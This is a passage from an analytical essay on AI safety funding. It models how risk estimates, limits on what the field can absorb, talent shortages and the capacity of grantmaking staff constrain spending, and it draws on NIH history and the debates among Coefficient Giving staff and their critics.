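With the $150 million limit, the funder spends $150 million in all three cases. Without the research, it expects a net benefit of 300 × ln 8.5 − 150 = 492.0. With the research, the net benefit is 278.0 if p is 5% and 706.0 if p is 10%, and the average is still 492.0. The research is therefore worth nothing to this decision, although it would teach the funder something important about the world.

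Now suppose the research will show that p is either 1% or 9%, again with equal probability. The average is 5%, which is above the threshold, so without the research the funder spends the full $150 million.

| | Best x with the limit | Good done, minus money spent |
|---|---|---|
| No research, p averages 5% | 150 | 200 × ln 8.5 − 150 = 278.0 |
| Research shows 1% | 20 | 40 × ln 2 − 20 = 7.7 |
| Research shows 9% | 150 | 360 × ln 8.5 − 150 = 620.4 |

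The last two average 314.1, so this research is worth about $36 million even with the limit in place. All of that value comes from the chance of finding that p is 1%, because finding that p is 9% would not change how much the funder spends. If p is 1%, spending $150 million would buy only $85.6 million worth of good, a loss of $64.4 million, while spending $20 million would produce a net gain of $7.7 million. Finding that p is 1% therefore leaves the funder $72.1 million better off, and the chance of that is one in two.

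The same result can be seen on a graph. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms plots the value of the best available choice against the probability of some event. Information is valuable where the graph curves upwards, because a straight line between two points on it then lies above the curve. If the funder has no limit, the graph curves upwards everywhere above 0.5%, so any news about p is worth something. If the funder has a limit, the graph is a straight line from 4.25% onwards, because x no longer changes and the good done rises in proportion to p. News that only moves p within that range is therefore worth nothing.

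Skyrms also describes two manuscript pages in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a version of the theorem in the 1920s. Ramsey considered decisions that can be adjusted by any amount, much as a budget can. To prove that information always helps, he assumed that the best setting was never at either end of the range. Absorptive capacity violates that assumption because it leaves the funder at the top of its range.

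Research that would change p only slightly is not worth much, even to a funder with no limit. If the possible results are 7% and 8% instead of 5% and 10%, the value of the research falls from $17 million to about $0.7 million. The gap between the results is a fifth as wide, but the research is worth only about one twenty-fifth as much, because a budget slightly too large or too small does very little harm. This fits Beckstead's decision to reward only large changes in the Future Fund's estimates.

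His prize thresholds of 7% and 35% also test the model well. Suppose a funder whose estimate is 15%, as his was, expects research to settle on one of those two figures. Its possible future estimates must average out to its present one, so it must consider 7% more likely, by odds of five to two. With the invented numbers and no limit, it would spend $260 million at 7% and $1,380 million at 35%, and the research would be worth about $186 million. With the $150 million limit, the research would be worth nothing, because the funder would spend $150 million at either figure. A larger prize, of $1.5 million, was offered for moving the estimate below 3% or above 75%. Of these four thresholds, only 3% would reduce spending below the limit.

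None of this estimates what the contest was worth to the Future Fund, because nobody knows the fund's own V and C. Beckstead also wanted to find out whether the fund was concentrating on entirely the wrong aspects of AI, and a model with a single total can't put a value on learning that.

The theorem is about expected results, so true evidence can still mislead in a particular case. It also assumes that gathering evidence doesn't change what is being studied. Skyrms's example of a test that does is from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it. Research into AI risk could have a more useful side effect if it persuaded able people to enter the field and so raised C, but a funder hoping for that would be paying for persuasion, and should compare it with other ways of recruiting.

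Health economists use the same method to decide which uncertainty to study first. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the value of resolving one uncertain input the "expected value of partial perfect information". An AI safety funder could calculate this value separately for p, V and C. If the funder is well above the threshold, small errors in p or V will not affect its total spending, but any error in C will.

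### Changing the assumptions

The model holds λ, the value of a dollar elsewhere, fixed while p changes. If λ doubled, for instance because the funder found better uses for its money in another cause, p₀ would rise to 8.5%. The funder would then spend $80 million at a p of 5% and $150 million at 10%, so its budget would again depend on its estimate. But a funder may plan to save its unspent money for AI safety grants in later years. A higher p makes those future grants more valuable too, which raises λ. If p and λ both double, pV/λ is unchanged, and the budget stays the same even without a limit on what the field can use.

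The idea of logarithmic returns comes from work on research in general. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields made up of many separate problems, a law only in the loose sense that Moore's law is one. Cotton-Barratt explained in a companion essay why it might hold. Suppose the problems vary enormously in difficulty, with similar numbers at each level, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, each new batch will cost about twice as much as the last and do about the same amount of good.

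Returns are still roughly logarithmic when researchers don't know which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt modeled this in a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. An extra unit of spending did about a quarter as much good when the total was 1,000 units as when it was 200. If returns were exactly logarithmic, it would have done a fifth as much.

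Some evidence from real fields supports the law. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that this may have other causes. Neither case is close to AI safety, and the law works worst at the very beginning of a field, when returns may be higher. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which Cotton-Barratt cites, found that the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors while a field was young, and with the logarithm only once the field had matured.

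For a funder with no spending limit, the effect of doubling p depends heavily on the shape of the returns. If the good done grew with the square root of spending, doubling p would quadruple the best budget. In Jones's model, where returns fall off faster than a logarithm, raising the risk from 0.5% to 1% and then to 2% raises spending from 8.3% of GDP to 15.8% and then to 23.2%, so each doubling adds about the same amount. But with any of these shapes, the budget stops rising once p is high enough that the funder wants to spend more than C, and assuming logarithmic returns only affects where that happens.

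A project may also return nothing until spending on it reaches a threshold. A post from the Global Priorities Project gives the example of a project with one part of unknown difficulty and another that will predictably take 1,000 units of work. Spending only 500 units on the project achieves nothing. If a field had a few projects like this, its budget would jump at certain values of p and stay level in between, with or without a limit on the total.

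The most important assumption, that the field can use $150 million well but nothing beyond that, isn't true of any real field. A funder that has made its best grants can usually find others that achieve less per dollar, perhaps because it has to pay higher salaries or support people who need a lot of supervision.

Suppose that beyond $150 million the same amount of good work costs twice as much. The budget still stops growing when p reaches 4.25%, and it starts growing again only at 8.5%, when work at double the price becomes worth buying. At 10% the funder would spend $210 million, including $60 million for work that would have cost $30 million at the original price. If the extra work cost three times the original price, the budget would stay flat until p reached 12.75%, so doubling p from 5% to 10% would again have no effect.

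The price might instead climb steadily from the first dollar. Suppose that once the funder has bought y million dollars' worth of work, measured at the original price, the next unit costs 1 + y/150 times that price. The budget then has no flat stretch. At a risk estimate of 5% the funder spends $133 million, and at 10% it spends $263 million, almost twice as much. It gets only 68% more work, because much of the extra money goes to higher prices.

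| What happens as the field fills up | Spending at p = 5% | Spending at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The field can absorb any amount | $180M | $380M |
| Good work runs out at $150M | $150M | $150M |
| Work beyond $150M costs twice as much | $150M | $210M |
| The price climbs steadily from the start | $133M | $263M |

The value of learning p changes in the same way. When work beyond $150 million costs twice as much, research that will show whether p is 5% or 10% is worth about $2.5 million. That is more than nothing, but far less than the $17 million it is worth without a limit.

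Funders' statements about the shortage suggest that worthwhile grants quickly become harder to find but don't run out. Some grants presumably fell just below the bar that Muehlhauser had in mind, and the Future Fund's regrantors kept finding small grants worth making. A funder in that position can treat its budget as fixed when its risk estimate moves by a few percentage points. If the estimate doubles, the funder needs to know how quickly costs rise beyond the grants it already makes.

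## What sets the supply of grantees and how fast it can grow

How quickly costs rise depends on which kinds of people a funder needs more of. A safety research group needs a founder, junior researchers to run experiments, senior researchers to choose the questions and check the results, and managers to handle hiring, contracts and payroll. By spending more, a funder can add some of these people within months, but others only over years.

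### Why the scarcest role sets the total

These roles are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. Suppose a research team consists of one senior researcher and four juniors, and one manager can look after five teams. A field with S seniors, J juniors and M managers can then run

number of teams = the smallest of S, J/4 and 5M

A field with 100 seniors, 600 juniors and 25 managers has enough seniors for 100 teams, enough juniors for 150 and enough managers for 125. It can therefore run only 100 teams, which leaves 200 juniors without a supervisor. Training another hundred juniors would raise that number to 300, whereas one more senior would add a team. Economists call the gain from one more unit of a resource its shadow price, which here is one team for a senior and zero for a junior. Once the field has 125 seniors, it runs short of managers, and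 more seniors would add no teams.

Real teams are less rigid, since a senior can take on one more junior by giving each of them less time. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about how far this can go. They described many talented juniors trying to enter the field and too few senior people to supervise them, even where there was money for more posts. Organisations therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision. They also rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, because hiring mistakes do more harm when supervision is so scarce.

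Teichman was reporting impressions, and MATS chose whom to approach. MATS was also asking for donations, though a programme that trains juniors has little to gain from saying that employers can't absorb them. Job advertisements fit his account. On 17 June 2026 the *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations. About four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and another 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and many jobs are never advertised publicly.

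Managers become scarce as organisations grow. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), which drew on 31 interviews, found that organisations with fewer than ten staff mainly wanted people to run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 also gave priority to managers and good communicators. Teichman, who did further interviews to update that report, found that some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but couldn't get new posts through their own bureaucracy.

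### How fast the field is growing

In September 2025, organisations devoted to AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. From 2010 to 2025, technical staff grew by about 21% a year, doubling roughly every three and a half years. These figures rely heavily on guesses about who at each organisation works on safety, and they leave out many university researchers who do relevant work but don't call it AI safety.

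Training programmes are large compared with the field's job growth. MATS runs at least three application cycles a year, with more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors in each cohort. Research fellowships of all kinds looked set to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole field employed the year before. If the field grew by 40% that year, its average rate since 2022, it would add only about 440 jobs.

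The real gap is smaller than that, because some fellows complete more than one programme and others go to AI companies, universities or governments. Graduates of a well-known programme also tend to find work. MATS reports that about 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. But the programmes are still expanding. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026), a job advertisement, describes a plan to double its staff by filling more than 40 roles a year. Each extra cohort of that size would also need another 50 or so mentors, and many of these would be senior researchers whom employers also want.

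New senior researchers take much longer to train. Suppose 100 seniors each supervise two juniors, about the ratio at MATS, and a junior needs four years to become a senior. About 50 juniors finish each year. If half of them stay and can lead research, and ten of the existing seniors leave, the field ends the year with 100 − 10 + 25 = 115 seniors. Funding more fellowships won't change that number for years, but recruiting 20 experienced researchers from other fields would raise it to 135 immediately.

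Policy work has a similar delay. Teichman spoke to fewer people in policy, but they wanted candidates who had worked in government and knew how agencies and legislatures make decisions, which people mostly learn on the job.

### What extra money buys when people are scarce

A funder that wants more senior researchers than exist can still spend more on the ones there are. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, starts from a simple identity:

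E = N × w

If the number of researchers can't rise, doubling spending on research just doubles their average wage. Romer thought this was a real danger in American science, partly because students knew little about the pay. His assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none supplied the range of salaries their graduates earned.

Higher pay usually brings in some more people. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of researchers, N, rises when pay, w, rises by 1%. If ε is constant, N is proportional to w^ε and spending is proportional to w^(1+ε). Doubling spending then multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(ε/(1+ε)).

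| Elasticity (ε) | More researchers when spending doubles | Higher average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

Hiring one more researcher costs a lab more than her salary if it has to raise everyone's pay to attract her. Suppose a lab employs 100 people at $200,000 each and ε is 1. To attract one more person, it has to raise pay by 1%, to $202,000. Its payroll goes from $20 million to 101 × $202,000 = $20.402 million, so the new person costs $402,000, about twice her salary. In general, the cost is w(1 + 1/ε), where w is the salary, so it is three times the salary if ε is 0.5. This is one way a funder could end up paying double for work beyond a certain point, as in the earlier model. A lab will spend less if it can pay new hires more without raising pay for existing staff.

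Nobody seems to have estimated ε for AI safety, but economists have looked at ordinary science. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used a large American household survey to measure how scientists' pay changed when the government spent more on research. Pay rose significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999), a magazine column about the study, adds that it covered 1968 to 1994 and that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. This makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising for some other reason.

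Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of government research funding may be 30 to 50% too high, because part of the money goes on higher wages for the same people. Companies with no government money also have to match those wages, so they can afford less research. The magazine column said that most of the money had gone on higher salaries, but Goolsbee wrote only of "a significant fraction".

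Later work is more encouraging. *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) found that a 10% rise in government-financed research led to a further 5 to 6% rise in privately funded research, where Goolsbee would have expected a fall. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes an earlier summary of the study, which put the effect at 4.3%. The study used data on industries in rich countries and on French firms. Because governments may support industries that are already growing, it relied on changes in defence budgets to isolate the effect of government funding. It also reported that companies had employed more research staff, so the increase wasn't just higher pay. Both results can be true if government money first raises pay, which then attracts more people into research.

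Goolsbee's physicists worked in a field where the American government paid for so much research that it could move wages across the whole profession. AI safety funders, by contrast, are small buyers in a much larger market for machine learning engineers. Many of these engineers could switch to safety work without years of retraining, and they know what they would earn, so ε may be well above 1 for them. It is probably much lower for people who can already lead a safety research programme, because there are few of them and AI companies want them as well.

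### A research budget that doubled in five years

The closest precedent for a sudden expansion is American medical research. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) covers the period from 1998 to 2003, when the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The increase was 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, or 66% after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research.

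The number of postdocs, the junior scientists who do much of a lab's work, increased rapidly, while the number of lab heads barely changed. Much of the increase came from postdocs born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. Another measure shows a smaller imbalance, with full-time senior faculty in the life sciences up 13% and postdocs in biology up 18%.

NIH's figures for new research grants show where some of the money went and what happened when the growth stopped. The dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

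| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average grant | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

From 1997 to 2003, the number of new NIH grants rose by 30% and the average grant by 59%. Bigger grants can pay for more assistants and equipment as well as higher salaries, so this doesn't show that the extra money was wasted. But Freeman and Van Reenen found little sign of extra research. American labs' biomedical publications grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine's share of the country's scientific articles did not rise. They also cite Jacob and Lefgren's study of applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000. Winning made only a small difference to how much a scientist published, though the difference was larger for younger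 scientists. Nobody knows how many papers there would have been if the NIH's budget hadn't doubled, or whether the papers got better.

After 2003 the NIH budget hardly grew, and by 2007 inflation had cut its value to 6.6% below the 2004 level. Researchers who feared losing their labs submitted more proposals while NIH was making fewer grants. The number of jobs had stopped growing, so the postdocs who had trained during the boom had to compete for them.

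Freeman and Van Reenen argue that a slower increase would have produced more, because opening five labs at once is likely to cause more than five times the disruption of opening one. For example, if disruption grew with the square of the number of labs opened in a year, opening ten in one year would cause 100 units of disruption, while opening two a year for five years would cause 20 (5 × 2²).

AI safety funders have some advantages over NIH. Congress sets NIH's budget every year, whereas a private donor can promise money for several years. A young field can also promote people faster than biology, where scientists wait a long time for independence. In 2005, the average scientist receiving a first major NIH grant was almost 43. But AI safety depends on a handful of donors, and one can disappear suddenly, as FTX did when it went bankrupt. A funder may also think it doesn't have time for gradual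 growth. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years. It argues that because organisations need time to expand, money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years.

### More dollars for each researcher

Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion or more in 2026, about six times the $168 million it committed in 2024. If the number of technical staff in the field grew by 21% a year over the same period, it would rise by only 46%, and commitments per person would roughly quadruple.

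Part of that jump may come from multi-year grants that count in full when Coefficient Giving approves them. In 2026 its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab known for its work on AI control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to), and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The $160 million for Resolution, the new alignment organisation, was Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to that point.

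Epoch AI seems to be growing at about the same cost per unit of capacity as before. Its grant comes to roughly $23 million a year, at least 2.7 times what Coefficient Giving gave it annually over the previous four years, and it plans to roughly triple its capacity. Redwood's grant is harder to interpret. The lab had perhaps ten technical staff in 2025, and $35 million a year would pay for 70 at $500,000 each, an invented figure. Either Redwood intends to become several times larger, or much of the money is for something other than ordinary salaries.

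Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to think about how they could use more money, and mentions larger compute budgets and higher salaries to compete for top people. AI safety buys so little of the world's compute that it can double its purchases without pushing up the price, whereas hiring twice as many senior researchers would push up salaries. Some experiments also need far more compute without needing more people to run them.

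Compute can replace some junior work. The organisations in Teichman's interviews expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical tasks within two to five years, as AI systems took over more of the coding and experiments. But they found that senior engineers used these tools much better, because juniors often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. Spending money on AI agents could therefore make the field more dependent on its seniors, although each senior would get more done.

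The value of higher salaries depends on where the recruits come from. If Resolution attracts people from universities or product teams at AI companies, the field gains researchers. If it mostly attracts them from smaller safety groups, those groups must raise their own pay or manage with fewer staff, much like Goolsbee's companies without government money. Coefficient Giving has also approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. These mathematicians would arrive with years of research experience, but most would still have to learn about AI safety.

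### Plenty of projects, few founders

By 2025 Karnofsky, who had left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, no longer thought the field was short of useful things to do. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, which 80,000 Hours recorded that July, he listed 39 projects he wanted to see. For example, researchers could train AI models to be deceptive to learn how to detect deception, or develop ways to stop someone planting secret loyalties in a model. He called this "well-scoped object-level work" and said people could usually tell whether they had solved the problem, which had rarely been true in earlier years.

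Well-defined projects should need less supervision and so put less strain on the field's senior people. But Karnofsky was describing projects he came across at an AI company, which already had the colleagues, models and computers. An outside funder needs somebody to turn the same idea into an organisation, which may be why Favaloro found so few technical grants ready to make. Karnofsky also has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders, and he was partly explaining why he had gone to work there.

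The head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team wrote in a recruiting post that Coefficient Giving and other funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. The gaps included technology for checking whether countries keep to an AI treaty, a better system for reporting AI incidents, and policy work in important countries that the field had neglected. Coefficient Giving has headhunted founders for such projects, and the team's head thought the results were very good, although headhunting takes much more staff time than assessing applications.

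Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* tries to do this on a larger scale. Besides the open call for founders, it has talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, direct outreach, and pitch days and workshops with other organisations. It is aimed at people who could start a company but would rather solve a problem that markets won't pay anyone to solve. Coefficient Giving thinks many of them work at leading AI companies. Project Tailwind puts more effort into approaching people individually than the Future Fund's open call did, but it is too new to compare the results.

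Incubators help some founders start new organisations. Catalyze Impact, for example, has introduced groups including Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks, and AI Leadership Collective, which runs fellowships for employees of AI companies. New groups compete for the same senior people as other organisations, unless their founders can do the supervising.

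### How to tell whether the money buys more work

Payrolls would give the first evidence. Suppose Redwood's annual spending triples while its staff grows by half. Spending per person would double, and the accounts would show how much of the increase went to pay and how much to compute. A funder could collect these numbers from every large grantee each year, and ask where new staff had worked before so that researchers who move between safety groups aren't counted as growth.

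Judging by the NIH figures, more staff and compute could still produce little. Counting papers would be a poor test, because a lab can publish more without learning anything that makes AI safer. Before a large grant begins, the funder could ask the lab to name the experiments it can't afford, then check two years later whether it ran them and whether any AI company or government used the results. Smaller grants may have enough applicants for funders to compare people who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, as Jacob and Lefgren did. For training programmes, the most useful number would be how many of each year's fellows are supervising other researchers five years later.

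## How grantmaking staff limit spending

Before a lab can spend a grant, somebody at the funder has to find the lab, check its plans and persuade a senior colleague to approve the money. A funder with too few people for this work will miss good projects, and to its staff that can look like a shortage of grantees.

### What each grant takes

In a 2023 advertisement for AI governance staff, Open Philanthropy said that a grantmaker finds an opportunity, works out whether it would do enough good for its cost, and writes up the reasoning. The grantmaker then follows the grantee's progress through check-in calls and later advises on whether to renew. Hazell (2026), who spent two and a half years in that team, stresses in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that grantmakers often change a proposal before recommending it. They might ask for a larger budget for one part of the work, make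 the second half of the money depend on milestones, or suggest a hire the applicant hadn't considered.

Someone then has to approve the grant, and one that looks obviously good to a specialist may not look that way to a chief executive with many other responsibilities. Hazell therefore spent part of his time making the case for grants to colleagues. In 2025 another member of the team said that the senior staff who approved grants were so short of time that junior staff put extra hours into each investigation so that the senior staff wouldn't have to ask follow-up questions.

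Active grantmaking takes longer because no applicant has done any of the work yet. To create a new organisation, a grantmaker has to:

1. work out what the field lacks, by reading and by talking to researchers, policy experts and other funders;
2. outline an organisation that would fill the gap;
3. find someone who could run it, and persuade them to try;
4. help the founder get started, for instance with key hires and introductions.

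Hazell found this work so loosely defined that it was easy to make no progress. He also guesses that he spent a third of his time on things other than grantmaking, such as advising grantees and hiring colleagues.

These accounts don't include the number of hours a grant takes, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a grantmaker works 1,650 hours a year and has 1,100 left after her other duties. The hours for new proposals include time spent on those she rejects, and the hours for active grants include time spent on failed searches.

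| Kind of grant | Hours per grant | Size of grant | Grants in a year | Total hours | Total money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 20 | $2M | 10 | 200 | $20M |
| New proposal | 100 | $1M | 3 | 300 | $3M |
| Active grant | 600 | $3M | 1 | 600 | $3M |
| All | | | 14 | 1,100 | $26M |

Renewals account for more than three-quarters of the money the grantmaker gives out and less than a fifth of her time. If she gave up the active grant and assessed six more proposals instead, she would grant an extra $3 million. She might still do less good, because promising applicants can try other funders, while the active grant could help start an organisation that doesn't yet exist.

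The example also shows why a shortage of founders is hard to separate from a shortage of staff. In a footnote to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser accepts that founders are a separate bottleneck, but adds that grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time looking. Most of his team's successes had come from people outside its immediate network, so a team with no time to look would have concluded that such people didn't exist.

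### One person for technical safety

By 2023 Cotra had moved from research into grantmaking and was the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants. She had started in late 2022 and spent her first few months on researchers who had lost their funding when FTX collapsed. After that, renewals and referrals from existing advisers took up much of her time. She held off on inviting open applications because she could not have kept up with them.

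She was also wary of new organisations, writing that those with young or inexperienced founders often ran into complications. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to retrain. Senior staff hadn't had time to settle on a policy for such grants, so each one needed more thought and the team was more hesitant to take it on. The lack of staff therefore made it harder for founders to get money, a year after the Future Fund had complained that founders were scarce.

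Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022 and she had recommended a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought the total could "pretty readily double or more" with more people to evaluate and process grants. She was recruiting at the time, in a hiring round for more than 20 jobs.

Her footnote complicates the claim, because both totals were considerably larger than those of the several years before, when more people worked on technical grants. Daniel Dewey ran the programme at first. By about 2020 it had a team of three led by Beckstead, and Bergal helped half-time. Dewey, Beckstead and the third member, Catherine Olsson, all left for other roles in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the bigger grants until he moved on too.

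Open Philanthropy gave away more with a smaller team, so staff numbers alone can't have set the total in the earlier years. Perhaps there were fewer good grantees then, as the funders said at the time. By 2023 the field had grown and the team had shrunk, which would make staff the limit rather than grantees. Favaloro later said the team lacked capacity partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But his team found few ready projects when it looked, so more people to assess proposals might not have moved much more money unless some of them had created projects.

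### A reader's arithmetic

In March 2024, Open Philanthropy's chief executive wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the previous year's expansion of work on global catastrophic risks had been "more about staffing than funding" (Berger 2024). One lesson he listed was to hire more aggressively in that area. The organisation aimed to roughly double its spending on these risks over the next few years, provided it could find sufficiently cost-effective grants.

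One reader thought this far too cautious given the size and timing of the risk. Open Philanthropy seemed to have spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year. That was less than 1% of the more than $20 billion the reader assumed it could eventually spend in total, and doubling it to at most $300 million would still use less than 2%. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, puts the total risk over the next century at about 17%, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. Many people who had thought hard about timelines expected AI to match human abilities within ten years, and some within five. The reader also doubted that good grants would run out below $300 million, because training programmes and research by people without mentors could absorb a lot of money.

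A staff member replied that, at least for now, the main reason for the low spending was "lack of staff capacity". Open Philanthropy was trying hard to hire but was not finding as many qualified candidates as it wanted. The staff member did not comment on the risk figures. If the staff member was right, spending would have stayed about the same until Open Philanthropy hired more grantmakers, even if everyone there had doubled their estimate of the risk.

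Someone then pointed out that Open Philanthropy could, in theory, give away more dollars per hour of staff time, a possibility that became important two years later.

### Thirty to sixty people

By March 2026 Hazell had left Coefficient Giving and was about to join Astralis. He estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raised it to perhaps 70 to 90.

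The main funders expected to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, or $31–62 million per person if divided among 30 to 60 people. The funders in Manifund's list reported about 140 staff working on AI safety, which lowers the figure to $13 million each, but that list came out months later and includes people who don't investigate grants. Hazell thought each grantmaker was directing tens of millions of dollars a year. He had regularly seen plausibly fundable proposals wait too long or get rejected, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

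In his May 2026 hiring post, Muehlhauser estimated that a new grantmaker's first-year grants would total more than $30 million, and plausibly more than $100 million. Hiring her raises spending by less than that total, because some of those grants would have been made without her. Suppose she handles $30 million, her colleagues would have handled $12 million of it anyway, and training her takes time in which her manager would have granted another $5 million. Hiring her then raises that year's spending by $13 million. Muehlhauser thought the loss from failing to hire was larger, but he also thought the money would usually sit in an account for another year, so even by his estimate most of the loss is a delay.

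Some readers doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, assumed about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is about three organisations per grantmaker, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments that don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the ratio leaves out people who would join the field if somebody funded them, and that recruiting them was one of the team's top priorities. Abramovitch accepted that recruiting takes longer, but said that if there is more money than good projects, it might be better for grantmakers to run projects themselves.

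In July, Aaron Scher argued that the field had plenty of money and too few strong applicants, so the value of another grantmaker depended mainly on whether active grantmaking works. He suspected that active grantmaking was very hard and hadn't seen evidence to the contrary.

There is little public evidence on how many hours it takes to create one good organisation. Hazell quotes Berger's example of MATS, a student side project when Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and each cohort now has about 100. That was an excellent grant, but it went to people who already had a project, and Berger chose the example because it had worked. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to publish. Without a list of failed searches, an outsider can't tell how many hours each success takes.

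### The dispute over five organisations

Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, raised a more concrete objection on 17 May. He said he could immediately name five organisations that could each spend an extra $10 million and do more good than harm, even by Coefficient Giving's own standards. His examples were Palisade and Apollo, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models; METR, which measures what AI systems can do; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He admitted he hadn't thought the list through.

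If he was right, a funder could grant $50 million with hardly any searching. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already worked this way. It took on temporary assessors who knew the field, gave them a month or two, and granted millions of dollars to groups that seemed good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this was easy and worked, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it was hard, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was doing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient Giving begged for grantmakers and these organisations still lacked money.

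Muehlhauser replied the next day. He declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving rated highly might still have a funding gap.

| Reason for the gap | Would more staff at Coefficient Giving close it? |
|---|---|
| The organisation wants a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer | No |
| It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet the funding bar | No, unless they find it a better use for the money |
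| It got a grant recently and has since found room for more | Yes, because staff can't recheck every grantee every few months |
| It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or expansion | Yes |

Only the recent grants and the queue involve staff limits. An organisation that wants a wider range of funders needs other donors, or more grantmakers working for those donors. A grant can easily do more good than harm, which is all Alexander claimed, and still fall below the funding bar. Muehlhauser didn't say how many organisations were in each position. If most of the $50 million was below the bar, most of the gap would have remained even with ten more grantmakers.

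Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year. Recent grants could plausibly explain some of the gaps, though she acknowledged that the grants might have been smaller than Alexander had in mind. A reader called Larks suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. This would take a little staff time and could keep the fund from backing a group that Coefficient Giving had doubts about. Muehlhauser said he knew of such cases in the fund's latest round.

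Alexander's dilemma seems too stark. A knowledgeable person can probably judge fairly quickly whether a well-known group could use another $10 million, while starting a new group takes far longer. Muehlhauser expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and active grantmaking, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as far as he knew, made grants almost entirely in response to applications. So both funders can be doing useful work.

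But this answer weakens the original plea, because if new staff will mostly create organisations, the existing ones that could use more money will have to wait. That wait is partly due to how Coefficient Giving uses its staff. It had already closed an open call for AI governance proposals to free up time for active work. Muehlhauser said he would rather have had enough staff for both.

### How much of the limit was a choice

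A funder short of staff can hire more people or spend less time on each grant. Coefficient Giving received more than 1,500 applications for the grantmaker and generalist jobs it advertised in 2026, some of which were in biosecurity. A rejected applicant posted the figure as proof that the shortage was imaginary, but it is weak evidence by itself because many applicants may have been unable to do the job. Muehlhauser did acknowledge that the organisation often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned, because it would not hire below a high bar.

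One reason he gave was that managers had little time to spare. Coefficient Giving had hired several grantmakers straight from university or graduate school. He said they had moved a lot of money within 18 months, but the organization could hire only a limited number of them without more managers. A commenter replied that this seemed a poor reason to leave millions of dollars in the bank.

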